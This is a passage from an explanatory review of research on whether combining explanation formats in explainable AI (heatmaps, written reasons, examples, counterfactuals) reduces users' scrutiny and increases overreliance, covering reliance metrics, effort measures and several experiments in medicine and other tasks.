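# The short-circuiting effect in explainable AI: why combining several explanation formats can reduce user effort and accuracy

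## What the short-circuiting claim says

Explainable AI is the field of research on showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters most when a person makes the final decision, such as a doctor who may overrule a diagnosis or a loan officer who may overrule a credit score. The hope is that people who can see the reasons for a system's advice will notice when those reasons are bad. That depends on people paying attention to the explanation, but in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that many participants in their online study spent little time on it.

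The short-circuiting claim is the hypothesis that showing people several explanations of one AI output at once can lead them to examine the case itself less closely, follow the AI more often and make more mistakes. Some experimental results fit the hypothesis and others contradict it, depending largely on what the researchers measured.

Suppose a family doctor opens a photograph of a mole, and an AI system diagnoses melanoma with 87% confidence. The system also shows a copy of the photograph with the ragged lower edge coloured red, a short paragraph about asymmetry and uneven colour, and four earlier photographs of similar melanomas. The mole is harmless. The doctor has a fair chance of seeing that by studying the original photograph, but could also just read the system's output and agree.

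The red edge is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On an image, the scores become a heatmap; on a loan application, they would be a list of weights for income, existing debts and so on. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of how software presents explanations, calls the heatmaps saliency masks and the lists feature importance. A heatmap shows where on the mole the evidence lay, but not what the evidence was.

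A large language model can write the paragraph that explains a diagnosis, even if a different model made the diagnosis. In the experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), one model classified each mole and a second, GPT-4V, then wrote the justification. In one case, the classifier labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote a plausible explanation that the mole's two halves did not match.

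The four earlier photographs are an example-based explanation, which shows cases the AI treats as similar to the present one. Xu and colleagues used software that retrieved only images with the same label as the prediction. A doctor can therefore see that the mole resembles some melanomas, but not how many harmless moles it resembles just as well.

The panel could also include a counterfactual explanation, which shows what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, it might show that the system would have classified this mole as harmless if its border had been smooth. The format is probably better suited to lending, where an applicant can act on the explanation by paying off a debt. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest letting credit officers explore such counterfactuals.

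Two or more of these formats shown for the same output make a combined explanation.

### The four links

Written out as a chain, the claim runs as follows:

1. The system shows more explanation formats for the same output.
2. The decision feels easier, or feels already justified.
3. The user inspects the case less.
4. Errors rise, chiefly where the AI is wrong.

The designer of the display controls the first link, so it needs no proof, but it affects how to design a fair test. Researchers have to compare the combination with each of its formats alone and keep the AI's outputs the same throughout. An experiment that compares a combined explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of using several formats.

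Each later link needs its own evidence. The second is about experience, which researchers learn about mostly by asking people. "Easier" and "already justified" are also different experiences, because the doctor might find the panel tiring to read and still feel that the matter is settled.

The third link concerns behaviour and doesn't follow from the second. A heatmap could lead the doctor to check more, because it makes the ragged edge quicker to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) builds on this possibility, treating checking as effort that people weigh against its benefit.

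Nor does the fourth link follow from the third. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an evaluation of a prototype that advises on shift plans, with and without explanations. Eye tracking showed attention moving towards the explanation and away from the plan on which the decision depended. Yet the participants accepted about as much of the advice as before, with no significant change in their confidence either. They looked less at the plan, and no increase in reliance followed that the researchers could detect. (The comparison was between one explanation and none, so it bears on the third and fourth links only.)

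Errors can also rise without the third link. Someone might study the mole for just as long but do worse because the panel held too much to take in. Steyvers and Kumar warn about this kind of cognitive overload. If an experiment records only right and wrong answers, its results can't be used to distinguish overload from short-circuiting.

The fourth link includes the qualifier "chiefly where the AI is wrong" because less scrutiny reduces accuracy only in cases where scrutiny would have changed the answer. A doctor who skips the photograph and accepts a correct verdict is still correct. If the claim holds, accuracy should fall little or even rise when the AI is right, and fall much more when it is wrong. Combining formats can also have the opposite effect. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays, written explanations led to overreliance, and adding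 a heatmap reduced it.

### The name

"Short-circuiting" here means that the user makes a decision from the display without working through the case. The term is borrowed from electricity, where current in a short circuit takes an easy path around the component it was supposed to pass through. It is not a standard term in this research, and it has no known first use for this pattern.

Researchers use other terms for similar effects. The most common is overreliance, which describes the result but not how people reached it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, come closer to describing the process. They propose that people rarely think analytically about each recommendation and its explanation, and develop general rules of thumb about when to follow the AI, which psychologists would call shallow processing. Xu and colleagues use "AI deference" for a tendency to follow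 the AI whether or not it is right. The closest match is in Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, who found signs of "reduced inspection effort" when written explanations accompanied coloured highlights. They suggest that reading the explanations may have partly replaced checking the source.

Overreliance and reduced effort can occur separately. A person can overrely on an AI after long and careful study, or inspect very little while relying on an AI that happens to be right. A finding of overreliance therefore supports the last step of the short-circuiting claim but doesn't show that users put in less effort.

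### How researchers score reliance

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A person who avoids both shows appropriate reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experiment on second opinions, measures appropriate reliance as the chance that a person's decision matches a correct AI prediction or differs from an incorrect one. When there are only two possible answers, this equals the person's accuracy.

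Accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Here p is how often the AI is right, a is how often users follow it when it is right, and r is how often they correct it when it is wrong. In a task with two possible answers, the overreliance rate is 1 − r and the underreliance rate is 1 − a. With more than two answers, r must count only the cases where users reach the right answer, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis of melanoma may replace it with another wrong one.

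To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose doctors who see a single explanation format follow correct advice 88% of the time and correct 45% of the AI's errors. With a combined explanation, they follow correct advice 92% of the time but correct only 20% of the errors.

| | a | r | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
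| Single format | 0.88 | 0.45 | 79.4% | 83.7% |
| Combined explanation | 0.92 | 0.20 | 77.6% | 84.8% |

For the first accuracy figure, 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.794. The others come out the same way.

The doctors behave identically in the last two columns, and with the combination they miss more than half of the errors they used to catch. But their total accuracy falls by 1.8 points with the weaker AI and rises by 1.1 points with the stronger one. At an AI accuracy p of about 86%, the gain on correct advice, 0.04p, equals the loss on wrong advice, 0.25(1 − p). Anyone who tested this display with an AI more accurate than this and reported only total accuracy would have recorded the short-circuiting as an improvement.

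Real data show a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, both with and without an AI's help, in either order. The AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12 for every participant. Some participants saw only its prediction and a confidence figure, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written reason. No one saw more than one of these, so the experiment does not test the short-circuiting claim, but it does show the two parts of the formula moving in opposite directions. With only the prediction and confidence figure, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points over unaided judgement when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong, for a net gain of 4.8. With the written reason, the rise was 13.4, the fall was 21.1 and the net gain was 7.7.

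So the format that misled people most when the AI erred also gave the best overall score, because the AI was right so often. If people had reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, those given the written reason would have done better with no AI at all once its accuracy fell below about 61%. Below about 58%, the written reason would also have lost its advantage over the bare prediction. These figures are rough, since people might well grow warier of an AI that failed so often. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, likewise told Zewe that wrong advice hurt more than right advice helped, and that the overall gain came from having a very good model.

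The rate of agreement with the AI is no better as a summary, because the same rate can occur with very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

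Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better judgement either. In *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, Schoeffer and colleagues consider people who cannot tell good recommendations from bad and follow a fixed share of them regardless. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a task with two possible answers. Someone who follows 70% of its advice at random will be right 62% of the time on average. Following 90% at random raises that to 74%, even though the person is no better at telling when the AI is wrong.

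The relevant figures for the short-circuiting claim are a and r, reported separately, but many studies don't give them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, each selected because it used some objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported overall accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, so separate figures for a and r are presumably even rarer in the wider literature.

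Another difficulty with a and r is that a person can agree with the AI without relying on it. A doctor who studied the mole, concluded that it was melanoma and then noticed that the AI agreed has not relied on the AI, but a counts the case as advice followed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore counts reliance only where the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation differ. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed similarly record the person's answer before showing the advice, then compute two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

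These measures are cleaner, but they could miss a short-circuiting effect that would appear in ordinary use, where the verdict and its explanations are on the screen from the start. They require people to examine the case and answer before seeing any explanation. Answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes users think before they can accept advice. Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and doctors did worse on cases the AI got wrong when the AI's suggestion came first. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review had people answer first.

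### How researchers measure effort

Reliance scores provide evidence about the fourth link. Testing the second and third requires measures of effort, which are less common. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance. These measures don't show whether users looked at the case.

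Decision time is the easiest measure to collect, since software can log it without the user noticing, but it is hard to interpret when the displays differ in length. A combined explanation takes longer to read, so the doctor could spend more time in total but less time examining the mole.

Eye tracking deals with this by recording fixations, the brief pauses of the gaze on one spot, and adding them up for each region of the screen. The nurse-scheduling researchers could see attention move from the shift plan to the explanation, which timing the task would not have revealed. Fixations still show only where someone looked, not how they interpreted what they saw.

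Researchers can count how often people open evidence that sits behind a link or a button. Kamei and colleagues did this with 12 annotators, who answered quiz questions about fictional company documents with the help of an AI-written reply. Some replies contained planted errors, and a button opened the source documents. One version of the interface coloured suspect sentences by type of error. Another added a short written reason for each, making it a combined explanation as this report uses the term. Both versions used the same automatic error detector, so they differed only in presentation.

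With colours alone, annotators opened the sources 12.25 times per 20 replies. With written reasons added, they opened them 9.08 times. Quiz accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 86.9%, and completion time did not clearly change. The drop in source openings is consistent with the third link, but the sample was small (twelve people), and the statistical evidence for any difference between the interfaces on this measure was weak (p = 0.06) and depended on the choice of model. The accuracy result does not support the fourth link. In a later trial, Kamei and colleagues deliberately mislabelled half of the replies, and accuracy was 78.6% on those and 90.0% on the rest. They tested only the colours, so the trial cannot show whether written reasons would have made the errors harder to catch.

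Researchers measure perceived effort, meaning how demanding people say a task is, with a questionnaire, usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced in 1988. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used it in a study of people working with Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Adding an explanation lowered the ratings for mental demand and effort, but the three explanation formats did not differ significantly from one another.

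The annotators' answers suggest that such ratings can't replace inspection. Several annotators told Kamei and colleagues that the written reasons saved effort or let them answer at once, and as a group they ranked the fullest interface as the most useful. They also gave it the highest workload rating of the four interfaces in a questionnaire based partly on the NASA-TLX, although the differences were too small to be clear evidence. They had opened the sources less often with this interface than with colours alone.

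## Experiments that combine text, pictures and sound

The usual argument for explaining something in two media is that each can convey what the other can't. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answered questions about photographs and justified each answer with a sentence and a highlighted region. When the answer depended on someone or something leaning, which is hard to put into words, the sentence was correct but told the reader little, and the highlighted region was more informative.

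The researchers also asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly. Explanations helped, and this system's explanations helped more than those of a model trained to produce text only. But the participants saw the correct answer and not the system's answer, whereas a doctor looking at an AI's diagnosis sees the system's answer without knowing whether it is correct.

A second argument comes from cognitive load theory, which explains learning in terms of the limits of working memory. According to the theory, people can take in more when material comes through more than one channel, such as a picture with speech. Both arguments suggest that people who get an explanation in two media should understand it better and judge the case better, so neither predicts short-circuiting.

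### Does a second medium beat the better single one?

In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) drew on cognitive load theory to design an online experiment with 375 people. Each participant rated the credibility of four statements from 1 to 100. The statements came from data used to train automated credibility checkers, which was based on the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. The researchers divided the scale into four bands and gave each person one statement from each band, so random ratings would land in the right band about 25% of the time.

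One group worked without AI. The others received an explanation from a credibility-checking system, which gave the estimated probability that the statement was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. Some participants read this as text, some heard a synthetic voice read the same text, and some saw it as charts. Two more groups got the charts with either the text or the voice.

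| Display | Ratings in the correct band |
|---|---|
| No AI | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Voice | 55.6% |
| Charts and voice | 55.3% |

Adding text or a voice to the charts raised accuracy a lot. Adding charts to the text raised it by only 2.4 points, and adding them to the voice lowered it by 0.3, but neither difference was significant. Charts alone were the weakest format, possibly because these charts were a poor explanation. The text began by stating the system's verdict, whereas the charts, as the researchers describe them, left people to work it out from a bar showing a percentage.

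The experiment can't reveal short-circuiting, because the AI was always right. Someone who ignored the statements and copied the system's percentage would have got a perfect score. In the notation used earlier, p was 1, so accuracy equalled a, and there were no AI errors from which to calculate r. Overall accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth as people came to agree with the system more. They may have learned that it was reliable or stopped thinking about the statements. Either would have raised their scores.

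### When the AI is wrong

The chest X-ray experiment in *Fool Me Once?* is much more informative, because the AI was right in only 70% of cases. The participants were doctors and medical students trained to read such images, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, the finding with a heatmap, the finding with a written reason, and the finding with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier produced all the findings.

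When the AI was wrong, accuracy with the written reason alone was 7.3 points lower than with both formats and 6.2 points lower than with the heatmap alone. The combination therefore had the highest accuracy of the three displays with explanations. It would be expected to have the lowest if two formats generally short-circuited people more than one. Across all cases, though, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays.

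A heatmap most likely helps by showing the doctor where to look. Suppose the AI reports pneumonia and describes a hazy patch low in the right lung, but the heatmap highlights the collarbone. This mismatch gives the doctor a reason for doubt that the text alone would not have given.

The effects of explanation quality fit this account. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. An explanation may accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations that the radiologists rated highly misled participants into agreeing.

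The combination worked best when a right finding came with a good explanation or a wrong finding came with a bad one. Participants then scored 7.1 points higher with both formats than with the written reason alone, and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, the combined explanation lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a result just short of significance (p = 0.06). Explanation quality mattered less when people had only the written reason, which they seem to have found persuasive whether or not it was correct.

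The heatmap may have made people more sceptical, but scepticism alone doesn't explain the result well. Participants guessed that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons. They also agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only a written reason, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. General scepticism would help people on wrong findings but hurt them on right ones. Yet the combination did best when explanation and advice matched, and the AI was right in most of those cases.

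It is unclear whether participants compared the text with the heatmap. Those who correctly rejected a wrong finding rated less accurate heatmaps as more useful, which suggests that a nonsensical heatmap revealed the error. The researchers did not find this pattern for the combined explanation.

The result is harder to generalize to hospitals because the researchers chose cases to spread explanation quality evenly, and a hospital would see a different mix of matched and mismatched explanations. The researchers also ran many comparisons, and some results lost statistical significance after they corrected for this, but the combination's gain in matched cases remained significant.

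Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the opposite in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car and was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. Within each half, some participants also received a written reason for every verdict they saw.

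This is one of the few experiments that add further explanation to a verdict that already had one and score right and wrong advice separately. It is not quite a test of mixed media, because all the explanations were text and the pictures were part of what the AI had examined.

| Display | Correct advice followed (a) | Wrong advice rejected (r) | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
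| Overall and partial verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with a reason | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts with reasons | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw the fullest display had the highest total accuracy but were the least likely to catch the AI's errors. Partial verdicts made participants more likely to follow the AI, whether or not they were also shown written reasons. With those groups pooled, partial verdicts raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The drop was only just significant (p = 0.04), and a test across all four displays found no clear difference in how people handled wrong advice.

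Showing the partial verdicts cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0% for cars on which the two verdicts agreed, but changed almost nothing when they conflicted. The researchers had chosen the cars to make the AI equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that its advice was right.

Extra material helped with X-rays and hurt with cars, perhaps because only the X-ray material gave people something to check. Mishra and colleagues note that their partial verdicts and reasons described how the system had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. A heatmap also describes the system, but it directs the doctor back to a particular part of the X-ray. If this explains the results, the number of formats matters less than whether the added one gives people something to check. However, the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and AI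 systems.

### What people prefer

People often like combined explanations, and designers could easily take this as evidence that the explanations work. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) tested an app that recommends ways to cope with flare-ups of chronic pain. The 262 participants, who had all experienced chronic pain, described a recent episode and received recommendations with either a written or a visual explanation. The visual explanation listed themes from the person's answers and highlighted those that mattered most. Participants then described another episode and saw both explanations together, which the researchers call a hybrid.

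Among participants who had started with text, 73.7% preferred the hybrid, compared with 83.7% of those who had started with the visual explanation. Many participants said the text supplied detail and the visual gave a quick overview, though some found the two together overwhelming.

Their ratings were much less enthusiastic. Trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the hybrid and the single formats. They rated the hybrid significantly more useful, but that result is hard to reconcile with another analysis in the same paper. On a 100-point scale, the hybrid's average usefulness score was 1.6 points higher than the single format's among people low in need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) and 3.9 points lower among people high in it. Both groups still mostly preferred the hybrid.

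Participants also always received the hybrid second, so some of the preference could reflect novelty or growing familiarity with the app. More importantly, the study did not measure accuracy. It had no correct answers for whether someone in pain should try a mindfulness exercise, and the researchers did not test whether people understood the explanations.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) collected opinions and diagnoses from 33 physicians and medical students. They compared a heatmap, a box drawn around the suspicious area, a written report, a chatbot conversation and four pairings of these. The box with the report scored highest on all four rating scales, including 4.18 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.70 for the report alone and 3.67 for the box alone. However, combining formats did not always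 raise ratings, as participants rated the heatmap with the chatbot as less usable in practice than no explanation.

Each participant also saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with every method. With the favourite method, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Two cases per method are too few to show which display is safest, since one method may have been tested on a harder X-ray. But doctors can still make many wrong diagnoses with a display that gets the highest rating on every scale.

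*Fool Me Once?* found a clearer mismatch between the formats people preferred and how well they performed with them. On average, participants ranked the written reason best and the heatmap worst, below even the display with no explanation, but the written reason misled them most when the AI was wrong. Robbemond and colleagues cite an earlier example, in which Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) found that people preferred graphical explanations but were better at identifying the reading time of news articles with textual ones.

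A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis because of a convincing explanation usually still thinks the explanation helped when filling in the questionnaire. Ratings do provide some information, since the X-ray participants found explanations more useful on cases they got right. But people can strongly prefer a combined explanation whether it improves their judgement, worsens it or leaves it unchanged.

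### The evidence for each link

Some studies that seem relevant did not compare a combination of formats with each format alone. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, 213 participants adjusted the settings of a virtual cooker to make soft-boiled eggs, first without explanations and then with a bar chart, a list of rules or a written paragraph. The row labelled "Combined" in the results is easy to misread because it pools these three groups, each of which saw only one format.

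The egg experiment is still useful for examining the second link, that the decision feels easier or already justified. Mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100, while the share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the round with explanations always came second, although the researchers varied the eggs to limit learning. A task can evidently feel easier because the explanation is good, so a drop in perceived effort is not by itself a sign of short-circuiting.

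Few of the studies examined whether two formats feel easier than one, and their results differ. Robbemond and colleagues found no significant differences in trust or perceived usability between their displays. Wagner and Schlippe's participants thought that the box with the report would speed up diagnosis more than either alone. That opinion calls for caution, because participants in the X-ray experiment took 36.0 seconds per case with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with a written reason and 43.1 with both.

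These timings are also relevant to the third link, that people inspect the case less. The heatmap added 3.6 seconds on its own but only 0.3 when people also had the written reason. If they had read the text and studied the heatmap as carefully as when they saw each alone, they would have needed about 46 seconds, roughly three more than they took. The total time doesn't show where they saved those seconds. They may have skimmed the text, only glanced at the heatmap or spent less time on the X-ray itself, and only the last of these would be short-circuiting. The heatmap may also have helped them find the relevant part of the image faster.

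*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking with a combined explanation but had no single-format group for comparison. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with only the AI's verdict and then with a written explanation and marked regions as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. Seeing the images a second time may also have helped.

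The dermatologists fixated more often on complex moles and when they disagreed with the AI. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as a sign of higher cognitive load. It also suggests that the dermatologists didn't treat every case as settled once they had a verdict, though looking more closely may have led them to disagree.

The fourth link is that errors rise mainly where the AI is wrong. Of the mixed-media experiments here, the X-ray experiment tests this most strongly, and its results go against the claim. The car experiment shows the predicted pattern of errors, but Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants looked at the partial verdicts. They also made everyone spend at least 20 seconds on each car, which would have prevented the quickest kind of short-circuiting. Participants may have examined the cars as carefully as before and then given too much weight to the apparent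 consistency of the AI's verdicts.

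## Experiments that combine different kinds of explanation

A heatmap of a mole's ragged edge and a sentence describing that edge present the same reason in two formats. Explanations can also differ in the question they answer. Suppose an AI system advises a bank to refuse a loan. A feature attribution might show that income counted most against the applicant. The loan officer would need a counterfactual to learn whether a realistic pay rise would have changed the advice, and examples to see which past applicants the system treats as similar.

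Combining different kinds of explanation can therefore add information, whereas presenting the same explanation in a second medium may only repeat it. Researchers often pair the less common kinds with another kind. In their review of healthcare studies, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that only three of the 14 studies with example-based explanations used them alone. Six of the eight studies with counterfactuals added another type. Feature importance was more often used alone, in 36 of 58 studies.

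### Explanations that correct each other

The argument for combining different kinds of explanation starts from the ways people misread single ones. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of simple models and had them judge two statements about each, one on something the explanation conveyed and one on something it left open. Participants best understood feature importance scores and decision surfaces, which are maps of the inputs that lead to each output, but they were also most likely to read too much into them. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but misled fewer people.

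Counterfactual explanations can lead people to overestimate a feature's importance. An applicant who is told that an extra £4,000 of income would have secured the loan may conclude that income mattered most to the model, when the increase may only have been the smallest change that would have been enough for approval.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each prevents a misunderstanding that the other could cause. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution gives cholesterol the highest score, and the patient concludes that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that the prediction would change with lower blood pressure and more exercise together. Seen alone, the counterfactual might suggest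 that blood pressure and exercise are the main factors, but the attribution shows that cholesterol has the highest score.

Not every pair qualifies. Decision rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, because both describe which feature values produce which outcome. A counterfactual and a ranking of features across all patients overlap too little, because readers can't easily connect a change for one patient with the model's behaviour in general. Xuan and colleagues express the balance as a formula:

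IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here X is the original explanation and Y is the one added to it. H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, I(X; Y) is the part that Y shares with X, and IG is the gain. The best pair overlaps slightly. The terms come from information theory. The researchers don't specify exactly how to calculate them, but they suggest stand-ins such as an explanation's length or the number of features it mentions.

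The proposal came without a user test. In the 2023 experiment, feature importance was among the most misread formats and counterfactuals were among the least misread, so adding feature scores to a counterfactual could correct one mistake and introduce others. The correction also works only if people compare the two explanations, and someone in a hurry may read only the easier one.

A more basic limit is that even a patient who fully understands why a model predicts a heart attack may not know whether the prediction is right.

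### Predicting the model and deciding well

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output. The correct answer in this task is whatever the model outputs, while the correct answer in a decision task is the truth. The two differ only when the model is wrong. An explanation that makes the model's output easier to guess could therefore raise scores on a prediction task, but if it also makes that output more convincing, it could lower scores on a decision task.

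The best result for a combined explanation of this sort comes from a prediction task in *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024), which combined counterfactuals with alterfactuals. An alterfactual changes the input as much as possible, but only in features the model ignores, so the output stays the same. For example, a counterfactual might tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, but skin colour might still have influenced the decision. An alterfactual could show that the decision would have been the same whatever the applicant's skin colour.

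Formally, for a model M and an input x, the alterfactual is the input a that lies as far as possible from x while meeting two conditions. The model must give both inputs the same output, M(a) = M(x), and both must be the same distance from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one output from inputs that get another. The second condition rules out changes that keep the output the same but move the input closer to the boundary.

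The 131 participants, all aged 18 to 29, predicted whether an image classifier would label photographs of shoes as ankle boots or sneakers. One group saw only the photographs, and the others also saw generated counterfactual images, alterfactual images or both. Each participant made predictions for eight photographs, four of which the classifier got wrong.

People given both counterfactuals and alterfactuals predicted better than people given counterfactuals alone, by 0.69 standard deviations (p = 0.006). People given alterfactuals alone also beat the counterfactuals group, by 0.51, so the combination was about 0.18 ahead of alterfactuals alone. With roughly 33 people in each group, that difference has a standard error of about 0.25, which makes it too imprecise to show that adding counterfactuals to alterfactuals helped. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take nearly 500 people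 per group.

Combining the two explanations did not improve people's understanding of which features mattered to the classifier in general. Satisfaction was also similar across the three groups that saw explanations, at 3.54 for counterfactuals, 3.65 for alterfactuals and 3.58 for both.

Participants may have partly inferred the classifier's labels from what the pictures looked like. Mertes and colleagues trained their image generator to make each alterfactual resemble the class that the classifier had assigned. If the classifier mistook a boot for a sneaker, the alterfactual would tend to look like a sneaker. This resemblance helps people predict the classifier's label, but does not necessarily help them label the shoe correctly. The classifier was wrong about half of the eight shoes, so someone who predicted its labels perfectly and then adopted them would have mislabelled the same half.

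Combining explanation methods doesn't always help people predict a model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared several methods with a composite of them. LIME, a feature attribution method, raised people's accuracy at predicting a model by about 11 points on tabular data. Prototype explanations, which show representative cases, raised it by about 10 points when people had to predict the model's response to an altered input. The composite's gains in the same two settings were 0.3 and 7.4 points. Both had margins of error of about 10 points, so the composite may have helped somewhat, but it did not reliably match the better single method.

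### Highlights, examples or both

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people a decision task followed by a prediction task. In the decision task, participants used reference pictures to name the species of bird in 12 photographs. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could change their minds. The AI was right on seven of the 12, and participants knew only that it was about as accurate as an average person.

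One group saw the suggestion alone. A second also saw highlighting from SHAP, a feature attribution method that scores each pixel. A third saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, without labels. The combined explanation was those two photographs with SHAP highlighting on them.

In the results below, the underreliance rate is 100% minus relative AI reliance, and the overreliance rate is 100% minus relative self-reliance. Both rates therefore include only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's suggestion was right, but not both.

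| Display | Underreliance | Overreliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 58.9% | 11.2% | 66.9% |
| Feature attribution | 66.9% | 16.3% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 51.0% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Combined explanation | 49.6% | 27.3% | 63.4% |

The combination's underreliance was close to that of examples alone and well below 59.0%, the average for its two components. Its overreliance was higher than that of either component. At face value, this is the error pattern expected if the short-circuiting claim is true.

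The evidence for a difference in overreliance between the combination and examples alone is weak. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 6.6-point gap has a standard error of roughly 5.4 points. Casolin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two and concluded that the combination was neither better nor worse than its components. They had better evidence about examples in general. Pooling the two groups that saw examples, they found that these participants abandoned correct answers significantly more often than people who saw only the suggestion, and accepted correct advice significantly more often than people who saw only highlighting. These analyses were exploratory, with no hypotheses fixed in advance.

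The experiment is a poor test of the complementarity argument, because the researchers deliberately made the highlighting and the examples convey roughly the same information. It comes closer to testing whether people defer more to a fuller display even when it adds little. However, the researchers did not measure how closely participants studied the birds, and participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any explanation.

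Examples are not always the riskier component. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In an income-prediction task, feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance. In a stock-trading task, people overrelied more with examples than with feature-based explanations when the AI was highly confident. If a combined explanation tends to behave like one of its components, that component may differ between tasks.

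In the prediction task, Casolin and colleagues' participants used explanations to guess what the AI would suggest for four new photographs. Here, examples helped most when the AI was wrong and both example photographs showed the species it had suggested. In those cases, people who saw examples, with or without highlighting, were 33.6 points better at guessing the suggestion than people who saw only highlighting. Two photographs of the wrong species make the AI's suggestion easy to guess, but they can also make that species look plausible to someone deciding what the bird is.

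The difference between the tasks therefore explains some of the disagreement among these studies. The same examples that helped people predict the AI's mistakes were associated with more overreliance when people had to name the bird. But the tasks can't explain all of the disagreement, because the composite in *Evaluating Explainable AI* brought no clear gain even in prediction, and another experiment found that extra explanations helped people judge whether a model was right.

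### Finding a model's mistakes

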